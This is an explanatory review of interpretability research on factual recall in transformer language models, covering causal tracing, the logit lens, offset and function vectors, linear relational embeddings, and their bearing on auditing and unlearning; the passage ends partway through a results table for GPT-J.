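# Factual recall as vector arithmetic and what it implies for auditing model knowledge

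## How a transformer stores and produces a fact

A language model recalls a fact when it completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" and nothing earlier in the text gives the answer. The information has to come from the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers commonly write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Poland, capital, Warsaw), and have tried to trace how a model gets from the subject and relation to the object. For some relations, part of that computation looks simple. For example, adding one fixed vector to the model's internal representation of a country, or multiplying that representation by one matrix, gives something close to the representation of its capital.

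If a simple rule can extract facts from a model's internal states, an auditor could use it to look for facts that never appear in the model's outputs, or that its developer tried to delete. The auditor's trust in the rule should depend on how closely it matches the model's computation.

### From text to vectors and back

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each token as a vector. Much of the early research used GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 48 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and vectors of 1,600 numbers. If each word of "The capital of Poland is" is one token, the text has five positions, each with its own vector. Every layer changes these vectors a little.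 The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

A layer contains an attention block and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron; some papers write "feed-forward network"). Both work by addition. If h is the hidden state that enters a layer, a the output of the attention block and m the output of the MLP, then the state that leaves the layer is

h′ = h + a + m

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the running sum at a position the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added at that position. What a layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. Because the vector has so many dimensions, different layers can add to different parts of it without interfering with each other.

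Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of their linearly transformed hidden states, and adds the result to the hidden state at the current position. Information therefore flows only from left to right, so "is" can receive information from "Poland" but not the reverse. An MLP works on the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

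A linear map only scales and adds. For example, 3x sends 2 to 6 and 4 to 12. An affine map can also add a constant, so 3x + 1 sends 2 to 7 and 4 to 13. With vectors, a matrix replaces the 3 and a fixed vector replaces the 1. The function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0 is non-linear. It sends 5 to 5 and −3 to 0, so a linear map with those outputs would send their sum, 2, to 5, but this function sends it to 2. Any chain of affine maps is equivalent to a single affine map, but a transformer has a non-linear function in every MLP and another in the computation of its attention weights. There is therefore no general reason to expect that one matrix could replace the steps from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

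After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the hidden state at the last token, "is", into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. If the model recalls the fact correctly, "Warsaw" has the highest probability.

A researcher can also apply the unembedding before the last layer. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) did this with GPT-2's intermediate hidden states and named the technique the logit lens. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, and later ones gave words of the right kind. After the words "model with 175", for example, the middle layers favoured "million", while the text continued with "billion". The final answer frequently appeared well before the last layer. The technique can work because each layer adds to the same vector instead of recoding it from scratch.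 Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, similarly describe each MLP's output as an additive update to a running distribution over the vocabulary.

The lens can also miss information that the model has. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the text repeats a phrase, and GPT-2 correctly predicts the word "plasma" by copying it from earlier on. At the position of the prediction, the lens ranks "plasma" poorly until the very last layers, although the model must have kept the word available somewhere to retrieve it. The lens also fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two open models of the period, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).

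### The precedent: arithmetic on word vectors

The idea that a relation might correspond to a direction in vector space became popular before transformers existed. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained small networks on news text to predict words from their neighbours, which gave every word one fixed vector. When they subtracted the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and added the vector for "Italy", the nearest word was "Rome". The difference between "Paris" and "France" thus behaved like a "capital of" vector that one could add to other countries.

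Even the paper's showcase examples included errors. The step from "copper" to "Cu" also led from "gold" to "Au", but it led from "uranium" to "plutonium", and the step from "Japan" to "sushi" led from "France" to "tapas". These examples would score only about 60% on the paper's strict measure. Averaging the difference over ten word pairs instead of using one raised the best models' accuracy by about ten percentage points.

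The scoring also had a problem, because the search excluded the three words of the question. When Linzen (2016) included them in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the starting word ("Italy", in the example) in 93% of cases. For plurals, picking the nearest neighbour of the starting word, without using the difference vector, was right 70% of the time, so proximity explained much of the apparent arithmetic there. On a set of common capitals, going from city to country succeeded in 90% of cases and going from country to city in 53%, although the two tasks use the same difference vector with its sign reversed.

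Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, tested the method on forty relations with 99,200 questions. In one set of word vectors, the relation between countries and capitals scored highest, at 69 to 79% depending on a training setting. The relation between an animal and its young scored 1 or 2%, and the one between an animal and its shelter scored zero. Capitals, the usual example in this literature, are therefore close to the most favourable case.

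### Causal tracing

In a transformer, the vector for "Poland" changes from layer to layer and depends on the words before it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding which of these vectors, called hidden states, matter for a fact. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

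The first run is normal, and the researchers record every hidden state. In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, so the model loses information about which building the sentence concerns and "Seattle" becomes less likely. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore the hidden state recorded in the first run at one position and one layer, then let the later layers continue from there. The effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second.

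Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues recovered up to 6.6 points by restoring only MLP outputs at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. States in the last layers at the prompt's final token also had a strong effect, with attention contributing more than the MLPs, but any state that close to the output would be expected to affect the answer.

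Meng and colleagues also ran a check with the MLPs at the subject token frozen at their corrupted values. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, as expected if those states act through the MLPs above them. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve stored properties of the subject at its last token, and then edited facts by changing the weights of one such MLP.

### Three stages of recall

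Causal tracing locates influential states but doesn't show how their content reaches the end of the sentence. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly and arrived at a three-stage account of recall.

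In the first stage, enrichment, early and middle layers add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at its last token, whether or not they are relevant to the sentence. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to that state, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The same test on the average of the subject's original token vectors gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. The enrichment came mainly from the MLPs. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's last token cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%.

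In stage two, information about the relation passes to the final position. The evidence comes from attention knockout, in which the researchers block one position from receiving information from certain others over a band of neighbouring layers. Cutting the final position off from the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%, and cutting it off from the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The first drop occurred in earlier layers, so the relation arrives before the subject's attributes. The researchers found the same sequence for different word orders, such as "The capital of Poland is" and "Poland's capital is".

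The third stage is extraction, in which upper-layer attention heads at the final position retrieve the attribute that fits the relation from the enriched subject. Geva and colleagues used the lens to check whether the top token in each attention block's update to the final position was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, it was in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts. In those cases, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so the heads were doing more than copying the most prominent token there. Extraction also depended on enrichment, since its rate fell by up to half when the researchers fed the upper attention blocks subject states from early layers. In roughly 30% of successful extractions, the weights of an attention head linked the subject to the attribute, so models store facts in attention heads as well as in MLPs.

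The enrichment figures warrant caution because they rely on the logit lens, which Geva and colleagues call an approximation, especially in early layers. They also use a loose definition of "attribute" that includes any uncommon word from a passage about the subject. The knockout results depend on neither choice and are the stronger evidence.

### How far the account extends to other models

These findings come from models from 2019 to 2021, which are small by present standards. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models from several families. GPT and LLaMA models showed the pattern described above, with recall depending on early MLPs at the subject's last token. In Qwen models, early attention blocks contributed more than MLPs. A DeepSeek model behaved the same way, but it is a retrained Qwen, so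 it adds little independent confirmation. Severing the early attention blocks barely changed the outcome in one test, so the conclusion relies on a second test that switched them off entirely.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) complicates the account of enrichment too. It looks for the smallest set of layers that the subject's representation must pass through for the model to recall a given attribute. These sets often contain few layers, with gaps between them, and each layer is necessary. On this view, enrichment is a sequence of several steps that skips most of the model's layers, and the layers used differ from fact to fact.

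### Two jobs for the MLPs

MLPs contribute to factual recall in two separate ways, which summaries of this research often merge by saying that "MLPs store facts". In early and middle layers, MLPs at the subject's last token add information about the subject, and causal tracing detected this effect. In later layers, MLPs at the final position change the prediction itself. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives a clear example from GPT-2 Medium. The logit lens, applied at the final position of a question about Poland's capital, shows "Poland" after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after the layer 19 MLP adds its output. This late addition is the step that resembles arithmetic on word vectors.

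In the three-stage account, attention usually delivers the answer to the final position, whereas in the example from Merullo and colleagues it delivers the name of the country, which an MLP then converts into the answer. Geva and colleagues' own figures are consistent with both, since MLP outputs at the final position had the answer as their top token in 31.3% of prompts. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), a study of four open-weight models, also finds two routes for facts whose answer depends on a stated year. On one route, the year shapes the hidden state at the subject's last token, from which attention heads then read. On the other, the final position receives the year directly, and its MLPs turn that signal into a preference for the right answer. The contributions of the two routes add together, and most prompts use both.

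### What an auditor wants to find out

Auditors want to know whether a model still holds a certain fact, such as a private detail about a person or something its developers meant to remove. Asking the model is not enough, because it may always decline to answer questions about a person while still containing the information, as Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *TOFU*, a benchmark for deleting knowledge from models. So auditors turn to the hidden states. If the logit lens or a fitted matrix recovers "Warsaw" from the state at "Poland", the fact is readable at that point, but only an intervention, such as restoring or blocking a state, can show that the model uses the fact in that form. If the readout finds nothing, the fact may still be there, as "plasma" was.

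The last of these problems is most pressing in unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Those data are the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning as training a new model with the same algorithm on the retain set alone. Researchers use this retain-only model as the standard for judging methods that use less computation by adjusting the existing model.

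Such retraining takes a lot of compute for a large language model, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference there. Many evaluations look at the model's answers instead, which makes it easy to confuse removing the data's influence on the parameters with suppressing information in the output, a confusion that *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes. *Position* (2026) objects that many benchmarks reward a model for not disclosing the forgotten material, even if nothing was removed. Maini and colleagues avoid full retraining by inventing 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and teaching them to an existing model in a short extra round of training. Repeating that round without the authors in the forget set produces a genuine retain-only model for comparison.

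## A single added vector that turns a country into its capital

In the logit lens, GPT-2 Medium's top candidate for the capital of Poland changes from "Poland" to "Warsaw" when one MLP adds its output. To test whether that output is specific to Poland or has the same effect on any country, Merullo and colleagues took the vector from a prompt about Poland and inserted it while the model was processing other words. An offset vector is a fixed vector that moves the representation of any subject towards the object of one relation.

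### From argument to answer

Merullo and colleagues asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland, after a solved example for another country, and read the final position with the logit lens. The model has 24 layers, numbered from 0. In one run, layers 0 to 11 gave nonsense, "Poland" was the top token from layer 15, and "Warsaw" replaced it at layer 19 and stayed on top to the end. They compare this to a program that calls a function, get_capital(x). The country rises to the top during "argument formation", the capital replaces it during "function application", and the top token no longer changes during "saturation".

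On average, over prompts that a model answered correctly, the country's rank rises and then falls as the capital's rises, so the two curves cross in an X. Most of the six models showed this pattern, and it was clearer in the larger ones. The models ranged from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to BLOOM with 176 billion.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found the same order in the 12-layer GPT-2 small when the prompt contained no solved example. The country became visible at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. They also identified two attention heads that carry the country's name to the final position, and reported similar mechanisms in models as large as the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

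### Moving the vector to a meaningless text

The lens shows only which tokens a state favours, so Merullo and colleagues turned to an intervention. They started with v, the output of the layer 19 MLP on the question about Poland. They then gave the model random words repeated in a loop, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The obvious next word is "China", and nothing in the text concerns capitals. While the model processed this text, they replaced the outputs of the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 with v. If h is the hidden state at the final position before layer 18, and A is everything that the attention blocks in those layers add, the last hidden state is

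h + A + 6v

The six MLPs could no longer respond to the text, yet "Beijing" rose to the top.

Over all the world capitals, the average rank of the correct city improved from about 10th to about 3rd. It improved from about 17th to 4th for the capitals of US states, although v came from a question about a country. With a vector from a past-tense prompt, the correct past tense rose from about 7th to 3rd for regular verbs and from 6th to 3rd for irregular ones. The correct token reached first place less often:

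| Relation | Correct token on top | No real effect | No real effect on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 21.3% | about 37% | about 20% (US states) |
| Uppercasing a word | 53.5% | about 4% | about 5% (words other than colours) |
| Past tense | 7.8% | about 19% | about 22% (irregular verbs) |

The average ranks make the method look more reliable than it was. They are based on the mean of the reciprocal ranks, which are 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/10 for tenth. "About 3rd" means a mean of roughly 1/3, and the 21.3% of capitals that came first contribute 0.213 of that, so the others must have averaged well below third place.

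When the vector failed, the country usually remained the model's top prediction, though sometimes a wrong city replaced it, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Medium only weakly associates lesser-known countries with their capitals. That is plausible for such a small model, but the vector could also be at fault, and the intervention can't show which explanation is right. Words that the tokenizer splits caused further errors. For example, "purple" is one token but "Purple" is two, so an uppercasing vector has to make the model predict the fragment "Pur".

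Replacing a single MLP raised the correct answer but did not bring it to the top, and the gain was about the same at each layer from 18 onwards. The model may therefore make several similar updates over these layers, which would make the switch at layer 19 less abrupt than it looks in the lens.

The vector also affected questions asked without a solved example to copy. GPT-2 Medium tends to answer the question about Poland with a full sentence beginning with "The", even though the lens ranks "Poland" first in several late layers. Replacing the late MLP outputs with v raised the share of immediate correct answers from 5.6% to 33.0%.

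In GPT-J, the same procedure worked well for uppercasing but improved results for capitals only slightly, a smaller effect than in GPT-2 Medium. Choosing the layers had required manual analysis in GPT-2 Medium, so a poor choice of layers in GPT-J could explain the difference, but GPT-J may also rely less on a general capital vector.

### Recalled and copied answers

Merullo and colleagues also asked whether late MLPs matter for every answer or mainly for those the model recalls from training. They used questions about the colours of objects in a list, with two versions of each prompt that differed by a single character. In one version, the answer in the solved example was "Silver", so the model had to turn "brown" in the list into "Brown". In the other, the answer was "silver", so the model could copy "brown" directly.

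The researchers then removed MLPs from the top layer downwards. Removing 24 of them cut BLOOM's accuracy by 73 percentage points, to 1%, on the version that required a capital letter, but by only 17 points on the version that allowed copying. All six models showed the same trend for both colours and capital cities. When the prompt already stated that Warsaw was the capital of Poland, the lens showed "Warsaw" from layer 16 in GPT-2 Medium, without showing "Poland" first.

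This is good evidence that late MLPs contribute more to recalled answers than to copied ones. It doesn't show that they contribute by adding a constant, since removing an MLP also removes everything else it computes.

### When one vector fits several pairs

Whether an offset vector can work depends on how the subjects and objects are arranged. Suppose that each representation has only two numbers, and that the predicted capital is the one nearest to the result of the addition:

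| Country | Capital | Capital minus country |
|---|---|---|
| Poland (1, 1) | Warsaw (2, 4) | (1, 3) |
| China (4, 1) | Beijing (5, 4) | (1, 3) |
| Egypt (7, 2) | Cairo (7.5, 5.5) | (0.5, 3.5) |

The offset from Poland to Warsaw is (1, 3). Adding it to China gives (5, 4), which is exactly Beijing. Adding it to Egypt gives (8, 5), which is 0.7 from Cairo, 3.2 from Beijing and 6.1 from Warsaw, so Cairo is still the nearest capital. The offset needn't be exact for every pair, as long as its errors are small compared with the distances between capitals.

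If Cairo were at (5.5, 1), the result for Egypt would still be (8, 5), but Cairo would be 4.7 away and Beijing only 3.2, so the method would return "Beijing". The model could still recall Egypt's capital correctly. The method would fail because Cairo would lie in a different direction from Egypt than Warsaw does from Poland.

### Several subjects with one object

Relations in which many subjects share an object are harder. Spanish is the official language of both Argentina and Mexico. If the same vector v led exactly from each country to Spanish, then

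Argentina + v = Spanish = Mexico + v

and subtracting v would make the two countries identical. Adding a constant moves all points by the same amount, so countries that were far apart stay far apart.

An approximate solution may still work. If Argentina is at (1, 1), Mexico at (4, 1) and Spanish at (3, 5), the differences between Spanish and the two countries are (2, 4) and (−1, 4), which average (0.5, 4). Adding this average moves Argentina to (1.5, 5) and Mexico to (4.5, 5), each 1.5 away from Spanish. With no other language nearby, both answers are correct. But if Portuguese is at (5, 5), it is only 0.5 away from Mexico's new position, and Mexico gets the wrong language. A matrix can avoid this by multiplying the first coordinate by zero, which merges the two countries. This flexibility helps explain why a pure offset fits models' recall worse than a full matrix.

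Merullo and colleagues tested GPT-2 Medium for the same limit on six more relations. Three of them were not one-to-one: an animal and its kind, a person and their nationality, and a country and its official language. In these three, the subject did not become the top token in the lens before the answer did. The model still answered 73.2% of the nationality questions and 71.2% of the language questions correctly, so it could recall these facts some other way. They concluded that the mechanism appears only for one-to-one relations.

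That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. For these relations it relies on patterns in the lens, because the researchers did not repeat the vector intervention. Noun plurals, one of the three additional one-to-one relations, also gave mostly negative results. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) finds a similar sequence for questions with several correct answers. Attention first raises the subject at the last position, and deeper MLPs then promote the answers and suppress the subject. The subject can therefore rise before the answer in relations that aren't one-to-one, although this doesn't mean a constant vector would work for them.

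### Where the facts are

A single vector cannot contain the capitals of some 200 countries, at least not in a form that selects the right one for each. If u is the row of the unembedding that belongs to a given token, the score of that token after the addition is

u · (h + v) = u · h + u · v

where the dot means multiplying the vectors number by number and summing the results. (The model also normalises the state first, which doesn't affect the argument.) The part u · v is the same for every country. It can lift all capitals above all countries, but it can't favour Beijing for China and Warsaw for Poland. Only u · h can do that, because h depends on the country. The facts must therefore lie in the state to which the model adds v, in how that state is positioned relative to the unembedding, or in both.

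The results from the meaningless texts are consistent with this. Before the researchers inserted anything, the correct capital already ranked about 10th on average, out of more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

Attention may deliver part of the answer along with the country's name. One of the two attention heads that Lv and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small can convert countries into capitals. When they multiplied the hidden state at the country's name by that head's matrix and applied the unembedding, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. Some appeared even when they used the country's original token vector, before any layer had changed it. So in this model, an attention head before the MLP that completes the switch stores at least some capitals.

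Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested sums such as Athens − Greece + China in Llama-2 7B, using the hidden state of each word after a fixed phrase. The word nearest the result was the right capital in 47% of cases. When they first multiplied the hidden states by a matrix built from the weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings, accuracy rose to 80%, as good as the model's own answers after five solved examples. Accuracy held up when they kept only the 256 strongest of the matrix's 4,096 directions. The structure that makes the arithmetic work thus occupies a small part of the space, and other information about a word, such as its spelling, obscures it. The test only required choosing among the words in the test set, which is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary.

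*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how a model could learn to use such an arrangement. Leaving out noise and other meanings, Bu and colleagues write a country as 0.1a + b and its capital as a + b, where a stands for the relation and b identifies the pair. The difference is 0.9a for every pair, so adding roughly a to any country gives its capital. They prove that a simplified transformer trained on question-and-answer text learns to retrieve a and add it. Training on bare word pairs instead leads the model to memorise features of individual items. However, they assume that a country and its capital share b, the vector that contains the fact itself. Their plot of GPT-2 Medium's vectors roughly fits the scheme, and they limit their claim to some facts with single-token answers.

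*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives this regular arrangement of countries and capitals, for older kinds of word vectors, from how often words occur together. In its model, each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes that determine which words it tends to appear with. These attributes lead to constant differences between word vectors, which persist even if all the word pairs of a relation are removed from the training text. Arithmetic on such vectors can therefore return a correct pair that never appeared together in the text, so a correct answer need not mean that the training data stated the fact.

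### Function vectors and task vectors

Other researchers have found vectors that also make a model produce capitals but seem to work differently. Their experiments use in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from solved examples in its prompt.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) recorded what GPT-J's attention heads output on prompts with ten solved examples. They selected the ten heads whose average outputs did most to restore correct answers when the examples in a prompt were mismatched. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. They then gave GPT-J a country's name with no examples and added the vector at the last position after layer 9 of 28. The model produced the right capital in 83.2% of cases, counting only countries it had answered correctly with ten examples.

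Function vectors have their greatest effect in early and middle layers and almost none near the end, where the offset vector from Merullo and colleagues is most effective. If a function vector simply moved the state from country to capital, it should work in the late layers too. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers later non-linear computations that produce the answer.

Antonyms support that reading. An offset from "big" to "small" would also have to lead from "small" back to "big", so that

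big + v = small and small + v = big

If adding a vector v turned a word into its opposite, and adding v again turned the opposite back into the word, then 2v = 0, so adding v would change nothing. Yet adding the antonym function vector made GPT-J produce the correct opposite in 48.2% of cases.

When Todd and colleagues applied the unembedding to the capitals vector, the top tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The vector might therefore work just by making capitals in general more likely. To test this, they constructed another vector with nearly the same scores across the vocabulary. It produced the right capital only 29.0% of the time, so the original must contain something that these scores don't capture.

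Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, replaced a hidden state instead of adding to it. They gave a model solved examples followed by an irrelevant word, and saved the state at the arrow symbol where the answer would start. They then put this task vector into a prompt that contained only a new word and an arrow. Across 18 tasks and several models, this preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy with full examples, while prompts without the vector reached only 10 to 20%. For country capitals in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the vector's top tokens included "capital", "cities", "Paris" and "Madrid". Because the saved state came from a prompt with an irrelevant word in place of the country, it could specify the relation but not which country the model would later be asked about.

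Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single solved example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer, one example yields a rank-one matrix, which sends every input to a multiple of the same vector. Such a matrix can swap two vectors x and y only if y = x or y = −x. Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that task vectors would fail on tasks that run in both directions. In LLaMA 7B, a task vector turned lowercase letters into capitals with 91% accuracy and capitals into lowercase with 99%. Accuracy fell to 55% when the task was to switch each letter to the opposite case, while full examples gave 100%. Antonyms were an exception, at 73% against 83% with full examples, as one would expect if opposites lie roughly at x and −x.

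### Evidence from newer models

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Mistral, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The vector for each task was the average state after solved examples minus the average state without them. In the base version of Llama-3.1, adding the capitals vector at layer 4 gave up to 88% accuracy, with an average of 66.5% across eight prompt phrasings. Even with the vector added, the correct capital was among the logit lens's top ten tokens in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer.

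This contrasts sharply with the readable sequence in GPT-2 Medium, but part of the gap may come from the scoring. Nadaf counted an answer as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens had to show it as the next token, so a model that writes another word first would pass the first test and fail the second. After the last layer, the lens shows the model's own next-token prediction, so hidden information alone can't easily explain a low score there.

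Nadaf also trained a small non-linear network to read capitals from the hidden states of prompts without the vector. The network ranked the right answer in its top ten for 39.6% of held-out countries, 27 percentage points more than a control network trained on shuffled answers. The hidden states therefore contained some information about capitals in a form that the logit lens missed, most clearly around layer 2. The instruction-tuned Mistral behaved differently in a task about the colours of objects, where adding the function vector raised the share of answers visible in the lens from 1.2% to 91.8%.

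## A linear map fitted for each relation

Unlike an offset vector, a matrix can map two countries whose vectors are far apart to the same language. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) estimated one matrix and one bias vector for each of 47 relations and tested how often these reproduced GPT-J's answers. They call each matrix and its bias a linear relational embedding (LRE), a term from earlier work by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton.

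### From the full model to one matrix

After "Miles Davis plays the", GPT-J predicts "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state at the subject's last token, "Davis", after some early or middle layer. Let o be the last-layer state at the final position. Everything the model computes between these two points, with the rest of the prompt held fixed, is a function F:

o = F(s)

F contains all the later attention blocks and MLPs, so it is non-linear. Close to any one point s₀, however, a smooth function is nearly affine. Its first-order Taylor expansion is

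F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

where W is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F at s₀. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the output changes when the j-th number of the subject state changes. Multiplying out gives a matrix and a bias:

F(s) ≈ Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

An expansion around the state for Miles Davis should be accurate for states very close to it. It works for other musicians only if F is nearly affine across the region that musicians occupy, which the researchers wanted to test. They computed W and b at eight subjects of the same relation and averaged them. Each subject's prompt also included the other seven subjects and their answers as solved examples. The averages give the right map if F is an affine function plus an error whose value and slope both average to zero over subjects.

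This procedure takes derivatives of the existing model and requires no training. A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states, and it may learn the task from its training data instead of detecting knowledge in the model.

### Why the matrix needs scaling

The map as derived so far varies too little from one subject to the next. Hernandez and colleagues compared the change that W predicts between two subjects with the true change in F along the line joining them. The true change was about 2.5 times as large for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times for countries and capitals. They therefore multiplied W by a constant β greater than 1:

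LRE(s) = βWs + b

An example with single numbers shows how this can happen. Let F(s) = 5s − s³, with subjects at s = 1 and s = −1, where F is 4 and −4. The derivative, 5 − 3s², is 2 at both points, so W = 2. The biases are 4 − 2 = 2 and −4 + 2 = −2, and their average is 0. The unscaled map, 2s, gives 2 and −2, half the true values, because F is steeper between the subjects than at either of them. With β = 2, the map becomes 4s and gives 4 and −4. For a new subject at s = 0.5, it gives 2, while F gives 2.375.

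According to Hernandez and colleagues, W can have the right direction but the wrong size because layer normalisation rescales the transformer's hidden states before the model uses them. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that b is the same for all subjects, so if the part that depends on the subject is too small, b dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues set β once per model. For GPT-J they used 2.25, which raised the average score across relations from 43% to 59%.

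### Two countries, one language

Suppose again that Argentina is at (1, 1), Mexico at (4, 1), Spanish at (3, 5) and Portuguese at (5, 5), and put Brazil at (2, 2). Let the matrix W have the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and let b be (1, 5). With β = 1, the map sends a country at (x, y) to

(2y + 1, 5)

The map sends Argentina and Mexico to exactly (3, 5), the vector for Spanish, and Brazil to (5, 5), the vector for Portuguese. The first coordinate of a country's vector has no effect on the result, so it can hold other information about the country.

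Two subjects s₁ and s₂ get the same object whenever W(s₁ − s₂) = 0. For example, Mexico minus Argentina is (3, 0), which W maps to zero. An offset is the special case in which W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, give a theoretical reason why such matrices might exist. They construct a one-layer transformer in which each subject's vector has a separate block of numbers for each relation, and a small MLP selects the block for the relation being queried. Switching between relations is non-linear, but for one fixed relation, selecting its block is linear, and a matrix of zeros and ones can do it. When they trained small transformers on invented facts, the learned subject vectors were approximately sums of attribute vectors, as in the construction.

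### Faithfulness and causality

Hernandez and colleagues tested each map in two ways. If D is the step that turns an output state into token scores, then

faithfulness = the share of test subjects for which the top token of D(LRE(s)) equals the top token of D(F(s))

A faithful map predicts the model's answer from the subject state s alone, but it could do this using features of s that only correlate with the ones the model uses. The second test therefore changes s and checks how the model responds.

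Suppose the model gives "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens. Call their subject states s and s′ and their output states o and o′. If the map describes both, the bias cancels when one subtracts one equation from the other:

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

Solving for s′ − s gives the change that should turn the trumpeter into a guitarist, namely W⁻¹(o′ − o)/β. Larger edits worked better in practice, so the researchers left out the division by β and used

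Δs = W†(o′ − o)

where W† is an approximate inverse of W. They replaced s with s + Δs and let the rest of GPT-J run normally.

causality score = the share of edits after which the model's top token is the first token of the new object

The approximate inverse is necessary because W may map different subjects to the same output, in which case it has no exact inverse. In the language example, changing Argentina's language from Spanish to Portuguese requires an output change of (2, 0). The approximate inverse gives Δs = (0, 1), which moves Argentina to (1, 2) and leaves its first coordinate unchanged. The map sends this new point to Portuguese.

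An estimated matrix rarely contains exact zeros, but very small entries also cause problems. Suppose W has the rows (0, 2) and (0.01, 0), and the two output states also differ slightly in an irrelevant way, so the required change is (2, 0.1). W now has an exact inverse, which gives Δs = (10, 1). This shifts Argentina by 10 along the first coordinate just to produce the irrelevant 0.1. A low-rank inverse keeps only the directions that W transmits strongly and again gives (0, 1). For GPT-J, the best number of directions to keep was between 17 and 243 out of 4,096, depending on the relation.

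### Results for GPT-J

The dataset has about 11,000 subject–object pairs. Of the 47 relations, 26 are factual, eight concern common sense, six are linguistic, and seven concern stereotypes, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. GPT-J completed about 5,500 of the pairs correctly, and the researchers tested only those. They repeated each measurement 24 times with different sets of eight examples. A selection of the average scores:

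| Relation | Different objects in the data | Faithfulness | Causality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Country and largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country and capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete and sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Musician and instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Landmark and country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Company and headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
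| Person and father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
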